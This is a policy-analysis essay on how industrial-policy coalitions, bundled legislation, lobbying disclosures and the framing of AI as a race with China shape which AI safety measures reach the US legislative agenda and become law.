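# How Industrial-Policy Coalitions Shape Which AI Safety Measures Reach the Legislative Agenda

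## Industrial policy, legislative agendas and the two effects of bundling

Industrial policy is government action that favours chosen industries through money, infrastructure, trade rules or lighter regulation. Governments in the United States, South Korea and the European Union now pursue it for artificial intelligence (AI). The legislators who vote on chip subsidies, power for data centres and competition with China also decide which AI safety measures to adopt. These measures are rules or public bodies meant to reduce serious harm from AI, such as duties to test models before release and to report incidents, outside audits, liability for damage, and government testing institutes.

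Legislators often handle industrial policy and AI safety together. Bundling means putting provisions on different matters into one bill or one negotiation, and it can help or hurt a safety measure. Suppose a testing requirement for AI developers is in committee with some support but no date for a vote, while party leaders assemble a large bill on chips and energy. The requirement's sponsor may persuade them to include it in the large bill, where it can become law with the votes of legislators who mainly want the chip provisions. Or the committee's staff may spend the year on chips and energy while the companies that stand to gain from the bill ask for no new obligations, and the requirement never comes to a vote.

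Which of these happens depends partly on the industrial-policy coalition, which is the group of firms, unions, officials and legislators who back the same industrial measures, often for different reasons. It also depends on how proposals get onto the legislative agenda, the set of proposals that lawmakers give serious time to in hearings, committee votes, floor votes or negotiation into a larger bill. Political scientists have studied agendas and coalitions for more than sixty years, mostly in the US Congress.

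### How a US bill gets to a vote

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees with authority over its subject. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and, later, a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001), a study of how Congress uses very large bills, cites an estimate that 86 percent of bills fail between referral and the first hearing. A chair who dislikes a bill can usually stop it by leaving it off the schedule, without opposing it in public.

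A bill that clears committee needs floor time, which party leaders control. In the House, they work through the Rules Committee, which also decides what amendments members may offer. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule, and sixty of the hundred senators must normally agree to end debate, so a minority can stop most bills. Special rules let some budget bills pass by simple majority. The two chambers must then pass identical text. They settle their differences in informal talks or in a conference committee, a temporary panel with members from both. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman 2006) found that these panels increasingly added provisions that neither chamber had passed and removed ones that both had passed. Negotiators can therefore add or remove a safety measure very late, without a separate vote on it. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress needs two-thirds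 of each chamber to override a veto.

Because many people along this route can block a bill and none can pass one alone, members value a vehicle, a larger bill that is already advancing and can carry other provisions. The best vehicles are must-pass bills, which legislators feel bound to pass, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that keep the government funded. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* calls them "the last train to leave the station" and describes the pressure on party leaders to accept one more item.

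### Policy windows and limited attention

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the usual starting point for explaining why some proposals get a hearing and others wait for decades. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in terms of three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes in who holds office. The streams usually run separately. A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible incident that pushes a problem up the agenda, often opens the window.

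Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so advocates have to prepare solutions beforehand. They also note that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. For AI safety, this favours whoever already has a finished text when an accident happens or a large bill starts to move.

An industrial bill acts as a policy window that legislators opened to deal with competitiveness, so a safety proposal is easier to add if its sponsor can present it as an answer to that problem. Protecting model files from foreign theft fits this description, and technical standards that help domestic firms sell abroad can be made to fit it. Liability for harm to third parties is harder to present this way. If Kingdon's account is right, industrial bills should disproportionately carry safety measures that industry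 can also describe as useful to itself. The account works far better in hindsight, however, because an analyst can nearly always find a window once a law has passed.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from a different fact, that a legislature can deal with only a few large issues at once. They developed the idea in a 1993 study of US policymaking over long periods. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe two ways of handling issues. Communities of specialists, which they call subsystems, handle thousands of issues in parallel, out of public view, and change policy in small steps. Congress and the president, acting as whole institutions, take up high-profile issues one or a few at a time, and large changes tend to come when they do. Their example is crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, the share of Americans who named crime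 as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together and the issue went back to the specialists.

An issue often moves from the specialists to the whole legislature when its image changes. An issue's image is the mixture of fact and emotion through which people understand it. Civilian nuclear power had a protected position in US policy while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents led people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, new participants got involved and that position began to collapse. Venue also matters, because American policy can be made in many places and a campaign that fails in one can try another.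 For example, advocates who fail in Congress go to the states, and opponents of the states' measures go back to Congress.

AI has roughly two such rival images, one of growth and national strength and one of hazard. If legislators have room for only one AI bill in a session and frame it as part of a race with China, safety provisions start at a disadvantage in competing for space in that bill. This is the clearest mechanism behind crowding out. But the same theory gives a reason to doubt that crowding out is what usually happens, because if attention is so scarce, a safety measure on its own might never have received any. The industrial bill could be the only time the whole legislature considers AI. Baumgartner and colleagues add that reaching the agenda does not guarantee a major change, since opponents often weaken a reform at the decision stage.

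The idea of venue applies more directly to AI. If safety advocates win in state legislatures, AI companies will probably ask Congress for preemption, a national law overriding state laws on the same matter, and look for a bill to attach it to.

### Who joins a coalition, and what they will trade away

In *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), Paul Sabatier shifted attention from the issues to the people who spend years fighting over them, and recommended studying policy over a decade or more. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define an advocacy coalition as a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behaviour to a non-trivial degree. Its members may include officials, companies, scientists and journalists.

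The beliefs come in layers. Deep core beliefs are general values. Policy core beliefs concern the subject as a whole, for instance whether government should restrain the development of AI. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the threshold at which a reporting duty begins. Sabatier and his collaborators offered hypotheses about how these behave, and a few of them matter here:

- On major controversies the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for a decade or so.
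- A coalition will give up secondary points before it admits a weakness in its policy core.
- Leaders of groups that exist for a cause have less freedom in the positions they express than leaders of groups that exist for material gain.

Weible and Nohrstedt report that tests of the hypotheses about coalitions have given mixed results, with some members staying in their coalitions over time and others defecting.

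They also list four routes to major policy change: an event outside the policy area, an event inside it, learning, and a negotiated agreement. None of the four is enough by itself. Negotiation becomes likely in what they call a hurting stalemate, when both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case. A company facing many different state laws and a safety group with no federal law could be in that position. Under the theory, either side has little reason to settle as long as it can still win at the state level or in court.

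An industrial-policy coalition is usually looser than Sabatier's advocacy coalition. A trade union wants the construction jobs, a chip maker wants the subsidy, a senator wants to outpace China, and they need not agree about anything else. Most such members treat the safety text as secondary, so they can easily accept or drop it, depending on which a needed vote requires. The text's survival should therefore depend on whether someone whose support the bill needs treats safety as a core belief, and much less on the coalition's general attitude. This is an inference from Sabatier's framework, which deals with change over a decade and gives only loose guidance about bills that move within a year or two.

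### Provisions that pass inside larger bills

Glen Krutz studied which bills get into large packages and what becomes of them. He collected 3,190 bills that Congress considered seriously between 1979 and 1994, judging by their coverage in the yearbook *CQ Almanac*, and traced which ones leaders had put into omnibus bills, long bills that span many policy areas. Leaders included 511 of the bills, or 16 percent. Of these, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest.

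That gap of seventy points does not measure the effect of attachment, because leaders choose which bills to attach and some of the 511 would have passed anyway. But leaders did not choose only the easy ones. In Krutz's statistical model, a bill with an otherwise even chance of getting into a package had about an 80 percent chance if it faced opposition in Congress, and about an 89 percent chance if the president opposed it.

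In one of his cases, a federal airport development programme had lapsed in 1980. Several attempts to revive it had failed, partly because members disagreed about its direction and partly because the bill had to pass through five House committees and four Senate committees. In 1982 Senators Robert Dole and Bob Packwood attached it to a tax bill that already had wide support. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House subcommittee on aviation, thought this was a good approach: "We would otherwise have had contentious amendments offered."

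Krutz explains the practice as a pair of bargains. Members give up influence over the details by letting leaders build packages, and in return they get some of their own bills and local projects enacted. Presidents sign provisions they dislike because the package also contains things they want. Leaders risk losing their posts or provoking a veto if they abuse these bargains, so they tend to keep very prominent bills out. In the model, raising a bill's prominence to one standard deviation above average lowered its chance of attachment from 50 percent to about 6 percent. A similar increase in fragmentation, the degree to which committees share a policy area, raised the chance from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

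Those last two findings have opposite implications for AI. Committees on commerce, science, armed services and the judiciary all have some claim to jurisdiction over it, which should make AI provisions good candidates for a package. But prominence should count against the best-known safety proposals. If Krutz's pattern holds, one would expect packages to include modest measures, such as a testing programme, a reporting duty or money for a standards body, but not a famous liability bill. This is a long extrapolation, because his data stop in 1994 and only 14 of the 511 attachments dealt with space, science and technology, compared with 54 on defence.

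Bundling also lets provisions pass unnoticed, because members debate the main part of the bill and often do not know what else is in it. When Senator Robert Byrd was asked in 1998 whether he knew what was in that autumn's spending package, he replied that "only God knows what's in this monstrosity." This inattention can help anyone able to add text to the bill, whether a safety advocate with a small provision or a company that wants a clause suspending existing safety rules.

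### Issues that never reach a vote

All of these theories deal mainly with proposals that somebody is visibly pushing or blocking. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that political scientists who studied only open decisions missed half of how power works. They argued that people also exercise power through "nondecision-making", using prevailing values, institutions and procedures to confine decisions to "safe" issues so that certain grievances never come to a vote.

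Much crowding out takes this form. A chair does not schedule a hearing, or a sponsor hears that a clause would upset the chip companies and leaves it out of the draft. Neither event appears in a roll call. Nondecisions are therefore hard to observe, and critics raised this problem early. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) complained that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate issues that someone covertly suppressed from issues that a general bias in the system kept out, and that their approach did little for empirical work. The complaint is fair and applies strongly to AI, where the absence of a safety law could reflect suppression, indifference or the fact that most bills die. A claim of crowding out needs some evidence, such as an earlier draft that includes the clause, a cancelled markup, or a legislator's on-the-record explanation of why the text was removed.

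### The closest evidence: climate policy

Climate advocates have debated bundling for years. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports a series of survey experiments on whether Americans like climate policy better when it comes with economic and social programmes. The experiments used hypothetical proposals, some with an economic component and some without. Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support for the whole proposal by 6 to 14 percentage points.

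Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, attribute that gain to Democrats and report no change among Republicans. Their own results were less favorable to bundling. In August and September 2021, they asked 2,521 US adults, half liberal and half conservative, about four policies: a carbon tax with the revenue returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy at home or in business, and a requirement for 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030. A control group saw these policies alone. Four other groups saw each one paired with an additional policy and rated the pair on a four-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

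| Policy added to the climate measure | Overall support | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading roads, bridges and rail | No significant change | No significant change in polarisation |
| Economic redistribution | No significant change | No significant change in polarisation |
| Social justice provisions | Fell | Conservatives left, liberals did not gain |
| Pause on new environmental regulations | Fell | Liberals left, conservatives did not gain |

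The infrastructure pairing is the closest in either study to an AI bill that combines safety rules with data centres and power lines, and it had no detectable effect. The pause on regulation resembles a bill that offers companies relief from state rules in exchange for a national safety standard. If the public reacted to AI in the same way, that trade would lose supporters of regulation and win few of its opponents. The redistribution pairing's effect was in the same direction as in the earlier study but was not statistically significant. Anthropocene's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024) reports that the researchers cautioned against treating the results as advice never to bundle.

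More importantly, both studies measured only public support. A legislator deciding on a package also weighs what the leadership has offered, which firms employ people in the district, and what would happen if the bill failed. A bundle that leaves public opinion unchanged may still win the last five votes it needs in the Senate.

A second line of climate research studies coalitions. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, published in *Science* in 2015, Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that green industrial policy builds support for carbon regulation. Many economists prefer to start with a price on carbon, but the paper advises governments to start with benefits such as subsidies and tax rebates. Meckling's reason, according to *How to beat the climate crisis?*, an article from the University of California institute CITRIS, is that the coalitions for decarbonising energy get stronger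 as green industries form and grow. The passage quoted in Grist's *Want a global carbon price* describes a feedback in which subsidies create firms, the firms join the coalition, and the coalition can then win more comprehensive climate policy. The evidence is the record of actual decarbonisation strategies, so it cannot rule out that places already friendly to climate policy adopted both the subsidies and the regulation.

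Later work found the same pull among former opponents. According to *The decarbonization bargain*, a growing number of carbon-intensive companies that can decarbonise have joined green groups in demanding public spending, and the old fossil fuel coalition has begun to fracture.

AI may not follow this path, mainly because of who receives the subsidies. Solar-panel makers gain from a carbon tax because it falls on their competitors, so subsidising them creates a lobby for the tax. AI subsidies mostly help chip makers, data-centre builders and model developers. A testing or liability rule burdens the developers and, if it slows them down, also hurts their suppliers. Industrial policy for AI therefore strengthens the firms that the safety rule would burden.

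Auditors, testing companies and security vendors are exceptions because they would sell more under strict rules. A large developer that already tests its models may also want strict rules, so that its rivals bear the same cost. This raises the separate worry of regulatory capture, where regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The climate analogy holds to the extent that these interests are large and organised, and at present they look small next to the chip and data-centre industries. The two cases also differ in timing, because Meckling's feedback needs years for new firms to grow and start lobbying, and AI models change a great deal in that time.

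### Four outcomes and four questions

Put together, these theories allow four outcomes when legislators take up AI safety alongside industrial policy.

| Outcome | What happens to the safety measure | What would count as a sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Lawmakers drop, weaken, delay or never schedule it because industrial aims took the time, attention or votes | A proposal with real support loses its slot or its text as the industrial bill advances |
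| Riding along | It advances inside a bill that moves mainly for industrial reasons | The same text had stalled on its own |
| Removal | Sponsors use the bundle to repeal, suspend or preempt safety rules | The industrial bill contains the overriding clause, and its sponsors had failed to pass that clause alone |
| No effect | It would have met the same fate anyway | The decisive obstacle or source of support was there before the bundle |

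One bill can produce several of these at once, for example by enacting a federal reporting duty while overriding stricter state laws. "No effect" deserves more weight than people usually give it in political argument. The great majority of bills never get a hearing, so it is normal for an AI safety bill to die in committee, and an industrial bill that passed in the same year may have had nothing to do with it.

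To tell the outcomes apart, one can put the same four questions to every case.

1. *Why did the bill move?* A deadline, a focusing event, a subsidy that many districts wanted and a president's personal priority are different engines. If safety was the engine, the case tells one little about riding along.
2. *Who backed it?* The useful detail is which supporters the bill could not lose, and whether any of them cared about the safety text enough to walk away over it.
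3. *What happened to the safety text?* This means comparing versions, from the first draft to the enacted law, and noting changes in scope, penalties, dates and enforcement. A provision can survive in name after negotiators have taken out the part that would have bound anyone.
4. *What would have happened without the bundle?* No record answers this directly. The best substitutes are a stand-alone version of the same measure, a similar measure in another state or country that had no industrial bill attached, and the state of play just before the bundle appeared. Krutz's 28 percent is a rough starting estimate for a US bill that has already won serious consideration and travels alone. For one that has not had a hearing the estimate should be much lower, which makes a claim of riding along easier to support and a claim of crowding out harder.

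## What lobbying records and studies of coalitions can show

Lobbying records are the usual starting point for finding out who backed a US bill. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies, trade associations and hired lobbying firms must register with Congress and report every quarter on what they lobbied about. These reports are good evidence that a company was paying attention to a bill at a particular time, but much weaker evidence of what it wanted from the bill. They contain almost no information about how much the company spent lobbying on safety rules as opposed to chips or electricity.

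### What a disclosure contains and leaves out

A company that employs its own lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, including payments to outside lobbying firms. Each outside firm also reports its income from each client, so adding the two sets of reports together counts some of the money twice. Both kinds of report name the client and give one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The filer completes a page for each broad subject, under a three-letter code such as DEF for defence or ENG for energy. Each page lists the specific issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names.

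The filer does not have to divide the total among the pages or bills, or state whether it supports a bill. For instance, Anthropic and Nvidia both report lobbying on export controls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly argued for stricter controls on AI chips, while Nvidia, which designs the chips, has argued for looser ones. Adding their spending together as "AI industry lobbying" hides this disagreement.

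Much influence work falls outside lobbying disclosure law. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client lobbying does not count as a lobbyist. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither discloses the fees. Companies can also fund think tanks and academic research without listing the grants in a lobbying report.

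Election spending is the largest omission from lobbying reports. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Public First's opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who want lighter regulation. By September, Anthropic's contributions had reached $40 million (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). The company spent a little over $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, so its lobbying reports leave out more than nine-tenths of the combined total.

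Most of the federal figures also leave out state lobbying, although the states have passed much of the actual AI regulation. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) describes a dispute in Illinois in which OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills. OpenAI supported a bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic supported one that would require developers to publish safety plans and would create an incident reporting system. Both companies were increasing their federal lobbying at the time, so a reader who saw only those totals could mistake them for allies.

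### One report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June shows why a spending total is of little use on its own. The company spent $1.97 million that quarter, and the report has pages for seven subjects: computer industry, science and technology, defence, health care, consumer safety, energy, and labour. The computer industry page alone has 25 entries. One reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Others cover energy infrastructure, military procurement, and export controls together with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The list also names bills, including the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the annual defence bill.

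The science page repeats all 25 entries, and the defence page repeats 18 of them. All three pages list the same seven lobbyists and the same five bodies: the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. A reader cannot tell whether the lobbyists discussed standards with Commerce or only export controls. Energy infrastructure has its own page, with three lobbyists, but it also appears on the computer, science and defence pages.

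Suppose someone insists on dividing the $1.97 million anyway. Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker of lobbying, spreads the amount in each filing evenly across its issues. One could apply that rule to the seven pages, or to the 76 entries on them:

| Rule for dividing the total | Energy | Export controls | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each page | $281,000 | Nothing, because they have no page | Nothing, because they have no page |
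| Equal share for each entry | $104,000 | $311,000 to $467,000 | $78,000 to $233,000 |

The ranges in the second row depend on which entries one counts. The lower figure for export controls leaves out the Chip Security Act and the defence bill, whose entry covers AI, national security, export controls and the renewal of the Defense Production Act. The lower figure for safety counts only the entries on legislation and standards, while the higher one adds those on oversight and on a bill called the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Another entry covers reliability, cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security together, and I see no sensible way to assign it to either safety or industrial policy. All of these figures also assume that an entry that took one phone call cost as much as one that took a month.

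Comparing successive reports is more useful. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic filed three subject pages, named three numbered bills and listed contacts with Congress and the White House. In the second quarter it filed seven pages, named twelve numbered bills and added Commerce and the Treasury. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives a likely reason for the contact with Commerce. In June the department had imposed export controls that took the company's models offline and led to a rush to negotiate. The reports can date a change like this to within three months. In the cases that follow, they can therefore help check whether a company was active on a bill before a safety clause was dropped from it, though they cannot show that the company asked for the change.

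### How much the companies spend

In the widest count, Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year before. The total since the start of 2023 was nearly $300 million.

The $130 million overstates spending on AI regulation in one way and understates it in another, and nobody can say which error is bigger. Bloomberg Government searched the reports for keywords that included "robotics", "self-driving", "big data" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence". If a filing mentioned AI alongside tax and trade, the whole amount could count. But the figure leaves out what companies spent on their own lobbying staff. The rising trend is more reliable than the level, although part of it may come from lobbyists adding "AI" to descriptions of work they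 already did. "Every client has AI embedded now," said Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group.

Companies' own reports give a clearer series. Meta has been the largest technology spender throughout. It spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it was also fighting the government's antitrust case (Axios, 2025). It spent $5.8 million in the third quarter (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $6.5 million in the fourth (Axios, *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, 2026). The latest figure is $5.9 million for July to September 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

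The two AI developers started with much lower spending. LegiList, an unofficial copy of the filings, lists $100,000 for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2024. Axios (2025) reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025, when the company lobbied on the AI provisions of that year's budget bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, Anthropic had passed Nvidia, and OpenAI had almost caught up with it.

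| Quarter | Meta | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $8.0m | – | $0.36m | $0.56m |
| April–June 2025 | $5.8m | – | $0.91m | $0.62m |
| January–March 2026 | $7.1m | $1.29m | $1.56m | $1.02m |
| April–June 2026 | $5.99m | $1.25m | $1.97m | $1.20m |

Nvidia's spending looks flat, since NOTUS puts its 2025 total at almost $5 million, or about $1.25 million a quarter. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because the law lets companies choose how they count lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic used the disclosure act's definitions, while Nvidia used those in the tax code. The tax definitions include state lobbying and appeals to the public, but they cover fewer officials in the executive branch, which decides on chip exports. The totals don't show which company's figure would rise if both used the same method.

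The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) counted about $7.5 million in combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* must use a broader measure than the table, because its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the table's add up to $4.4 million. The increase is probably real, but POGO's third-quarter total can't be compared directly with the table's figures.

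Lobbying spending on the industrial side has also grown. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). That is still less than a tenth of what Meta spent. If spending determined Congress's agenda, data centres would rank well below the ordinary concerns of large technology companies, such as privacy and children's safety online.

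### Regulatory capture

Critics of this spending often call the danger regulatory capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, argues that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of doing this with safety rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." An industry can also get rules weakened or block them entirely, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

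The two kinds of capture have opposite effects on a safety measure. An industrial-policy coalition that includes large developers may carry a testing requirement into law if they want strict rules as a barrier to competitors, but it will strip the requirement out if they want weak rules. A company can also want both, for example a national testing standard that it already meets and an end to state liability laws that it might not survive.

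In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in the United States and how industry might bring them about. The experts worried mainly about corrosive capture, meaning weak or no regulation, and about rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. As ways companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 experts discussed agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 academic capture, in which industry money shapes research, and 9 information management.

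These numbers are counts of interviews in which a topic came up. They do not measure how often companies succeed, and 17 people chosen for their expertise may well have formed the same impressions at the same conferences. Still, the answers are a reason to look for influence before the final vote, when a committee decides what to work on. Lobbying reports are least informative about that stage, because a company that persuades a committee chair not to hold a hearing has no bill number to report.

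### What lobbyists do for legislators

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help allied legislators do more of what they already want to do. Lobbying could therefore influence the agenda without changing anyone's mind. Earlier theories, which treated lobbying as persuasion or as an exchange of contributions for votes, had trouble explaining why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them.

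Their model is based on the economics of household budgets. A legislator cares about progress on several issues but has limited staff, time and expertise to divide among them. A lobbyist offers research, draft text, vote counts and political intelligence on one issue. This help works like a matching grant because it is useful only if the legislator also puts in some effort. The same progress on that issue then takes less of the legislator's own resources, so the legislator works on it more, with no change in beliefs.

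A senator might care about both semiconductor plants and AI incident reporting. Chip companies can supply her office with site plans, job estimates and finished amendments, while a small safety group can spare one analyst for a week. She could sincerely support incident reporting and still spend most of the year on chips. This crowding out would not show up in her votes or public statements. Hall and Deardorff's model also allows the opposite result, since outside help with the chip bill might free her staff to work on incident reporting. Their paper is theoretical and does not determine which effect is larger.

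Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) examines which coalitions get a committee's attention. It uses data on which organisations publicly supported or opposed bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, information that disclosure reports lack. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different kinds of interest. The number of supporters and the campaign money they gave did not have the same association. Lorenz argues that chairs with little time want bills that can survive the rest of the process, and that diverse support is a sign that a bill can.

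This finding suggests that industrial bills have an advantage, because a chip or energy bill attracts manufacturers, unions, universities and local governments, whereas a stand-alone AI safety bill may have only advocacy groups and a few researchers behind it. It also gives safety advocates a reason to try to add their measures to an industrial bill, or to recruit supporters such as insurers and security firms for their own. However, the finding is a correlation, and bills that were already likely to advance may attract diverse supporters who want to be on the winning side.

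### How well money predicts the outcome

The most thorough test of whether the side with more money wins is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, whose work on attention the previous section described, and four co-authors. They drew lobbyists at random from disclosure reports, favoring the more active ones, and asked each about the issue they had most recently worked on, which produced 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the competing sides on each issue, measured each side's resources, and followed events for four years from 1999.

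Resources predicted success only weakly. On about six issues in ten, policy had not changed after four years, and where it did change, it usually changed a lot. The study gives two main reasons for the weak link between resources and success. Rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side, so the sides are more evenly matched than a list of the biggest spenders suggests. Existing policy also already reflects the balance of power from earlier fights, so wealthy interests often have little left to win and only need to prevent change.

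For AI, this means the advantage depends on who is trying to change the law. Developers who oppose a new federal testing duty can succeed just by keeping Congress deadlocked. But if the same developers want Congress to override state laws, they need a majority, and their money may help them much less.

The study acknowledges a limit in its sampling. It covered issues that lobbyists were already working on, and those issues reflected the concerns of organisations able to hire lobbyists. Problems that mainly affected poor people hardly appeared. Money could therefore matter a great deal in deciding which issues are actively disputed in Washington and still predict poorly who wins them. The study is strong evidence against reading the spending table above as a forecast of votes, but it provides much less evidence about crowding out, which happens mostly before a dispute becomes visible.

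### The race with China

Lobbyists also compete over how a bill's purpose is framed, and the most common frame in AI policy is a race with China. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". When he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, the hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". The titles show how differently the two chairs defined the problem that Congress should solve, but they cannot isolate the effect of the frame, because the committees were different and control of the Senate had changed in between.

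Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the fullest case that this frame damages safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to gain security through dominance. Abiri argues that each government removes safeguards because it fears the other will get ahead, and that both end up more exposed to accidents and misuse.

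Abiri attacks the belief on three grounds:

- *The lead does not last.* The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 9 percent to about 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that drops a safety rule for the sake of a lead may lose the lead within months and have no rule either.
- *Deregulation may not speed up innovation.* Clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, and Abiri argues that environmental standards helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD.
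- *Weak rules harm national security directly.* They make it easier for hostile groups to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons, and in the longer run they raise the chance that someone deploys a system nobody can control.

The essay explains the belief's survival by its usefulness to companies that prefer freedom and to politicians who prefer a simple story.

The first ground is weaker than it looks, because a lead can matter even when the gap on a public benchmark is small. What a country can do with AI also depends on how many chips it has to run the models, and if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow. Someone who believes this can accept all the dangers Abiri describes and still think that a rule binding only one side makes things worse. The disagreement is then about how much a particular rule slows development. A reporting duty probably takes a frontier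 developer very little time, but the race argument has real force against a licence that takes a year to obtain.

It is also unclear that framing AI as a race with China causes deregulation. The Biden administration combined rivalry with China and a safety measure. It restricted chip exports to China and, in a 2023 executive order, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report on their most powerful models. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Many legislators who invoke the race would probably oppose AI regulation anyway and use China as an argument to persuade colleagues.

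Framing AI policy as rivalry with another state probably matters mainly because it favors some types of safety measures over others, much as industrial bills do. Tests for dangerous military or biological uses, controls on chip sales, and protection against model theft fit this frame more easily than independent audits or liability do. Abiri's argument seems right about audits and liability but too broad for safety rules in general.

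### How often AI bills become law

Members of Congress introduced 558 bills with AI in their titles from the 114th Congress, which began in January 2015, to the 119th, which ends in January 2027. Fourteen of them, or 2.5 percent, became law. In recent Congresses, two or three percent of all bills have become law in their own right, so AI bills do not seem to face a special barrier.

The low rate makes a bill's failure very weak evidence of crowding out. If twenty AI safety bills each had an independent 2.5 percent chance of success, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all twenty failed, even if no industrial bill existed. For a bill that has already won serious consideration, Krutz's 28 percent is still the better comparison.

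A count by title also includes many bills unrelated to safety, such as those on training or research funding, and misses AI bills with other titles. Counts based on subject matter give different results. The think tank American Action Forum, which POGO cites, lists at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress and classes about half of them as attempts to mitigate harm.

The count also treats a bill as dead if its text became law inside another bill, which is the more serious problem for studying how measures ride along with other legislation. The AI in Government Act passed in a large spending package at the end of 2020, and the National AI Initiative Act passed in the defence bill a few days later, but the stand-alone versions of both count as failures. In these statistics, a safety measure that passed inside another bill therefore usually looks the same as one that Congress ignored.

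Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson worked around this problem for Congress as a whole. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), they used software to compare the text of apparently failed bills with enacted laws, looking for bills that had passed as provisions of other bills. They called these hitchhikers. More Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than became law on their own.

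The true rate for AI measures must therefore be higher than 2.5 percent, perhaps much higher, but researchers cannot calculate it by adjusting the total. They have to search the large laws of the same period for each measure's wording and check whether the operative parts survived. The same search can also find removals of safety rules that a count of AI titles would not include, such as a clause in a budget bill that suspends state AI laws.

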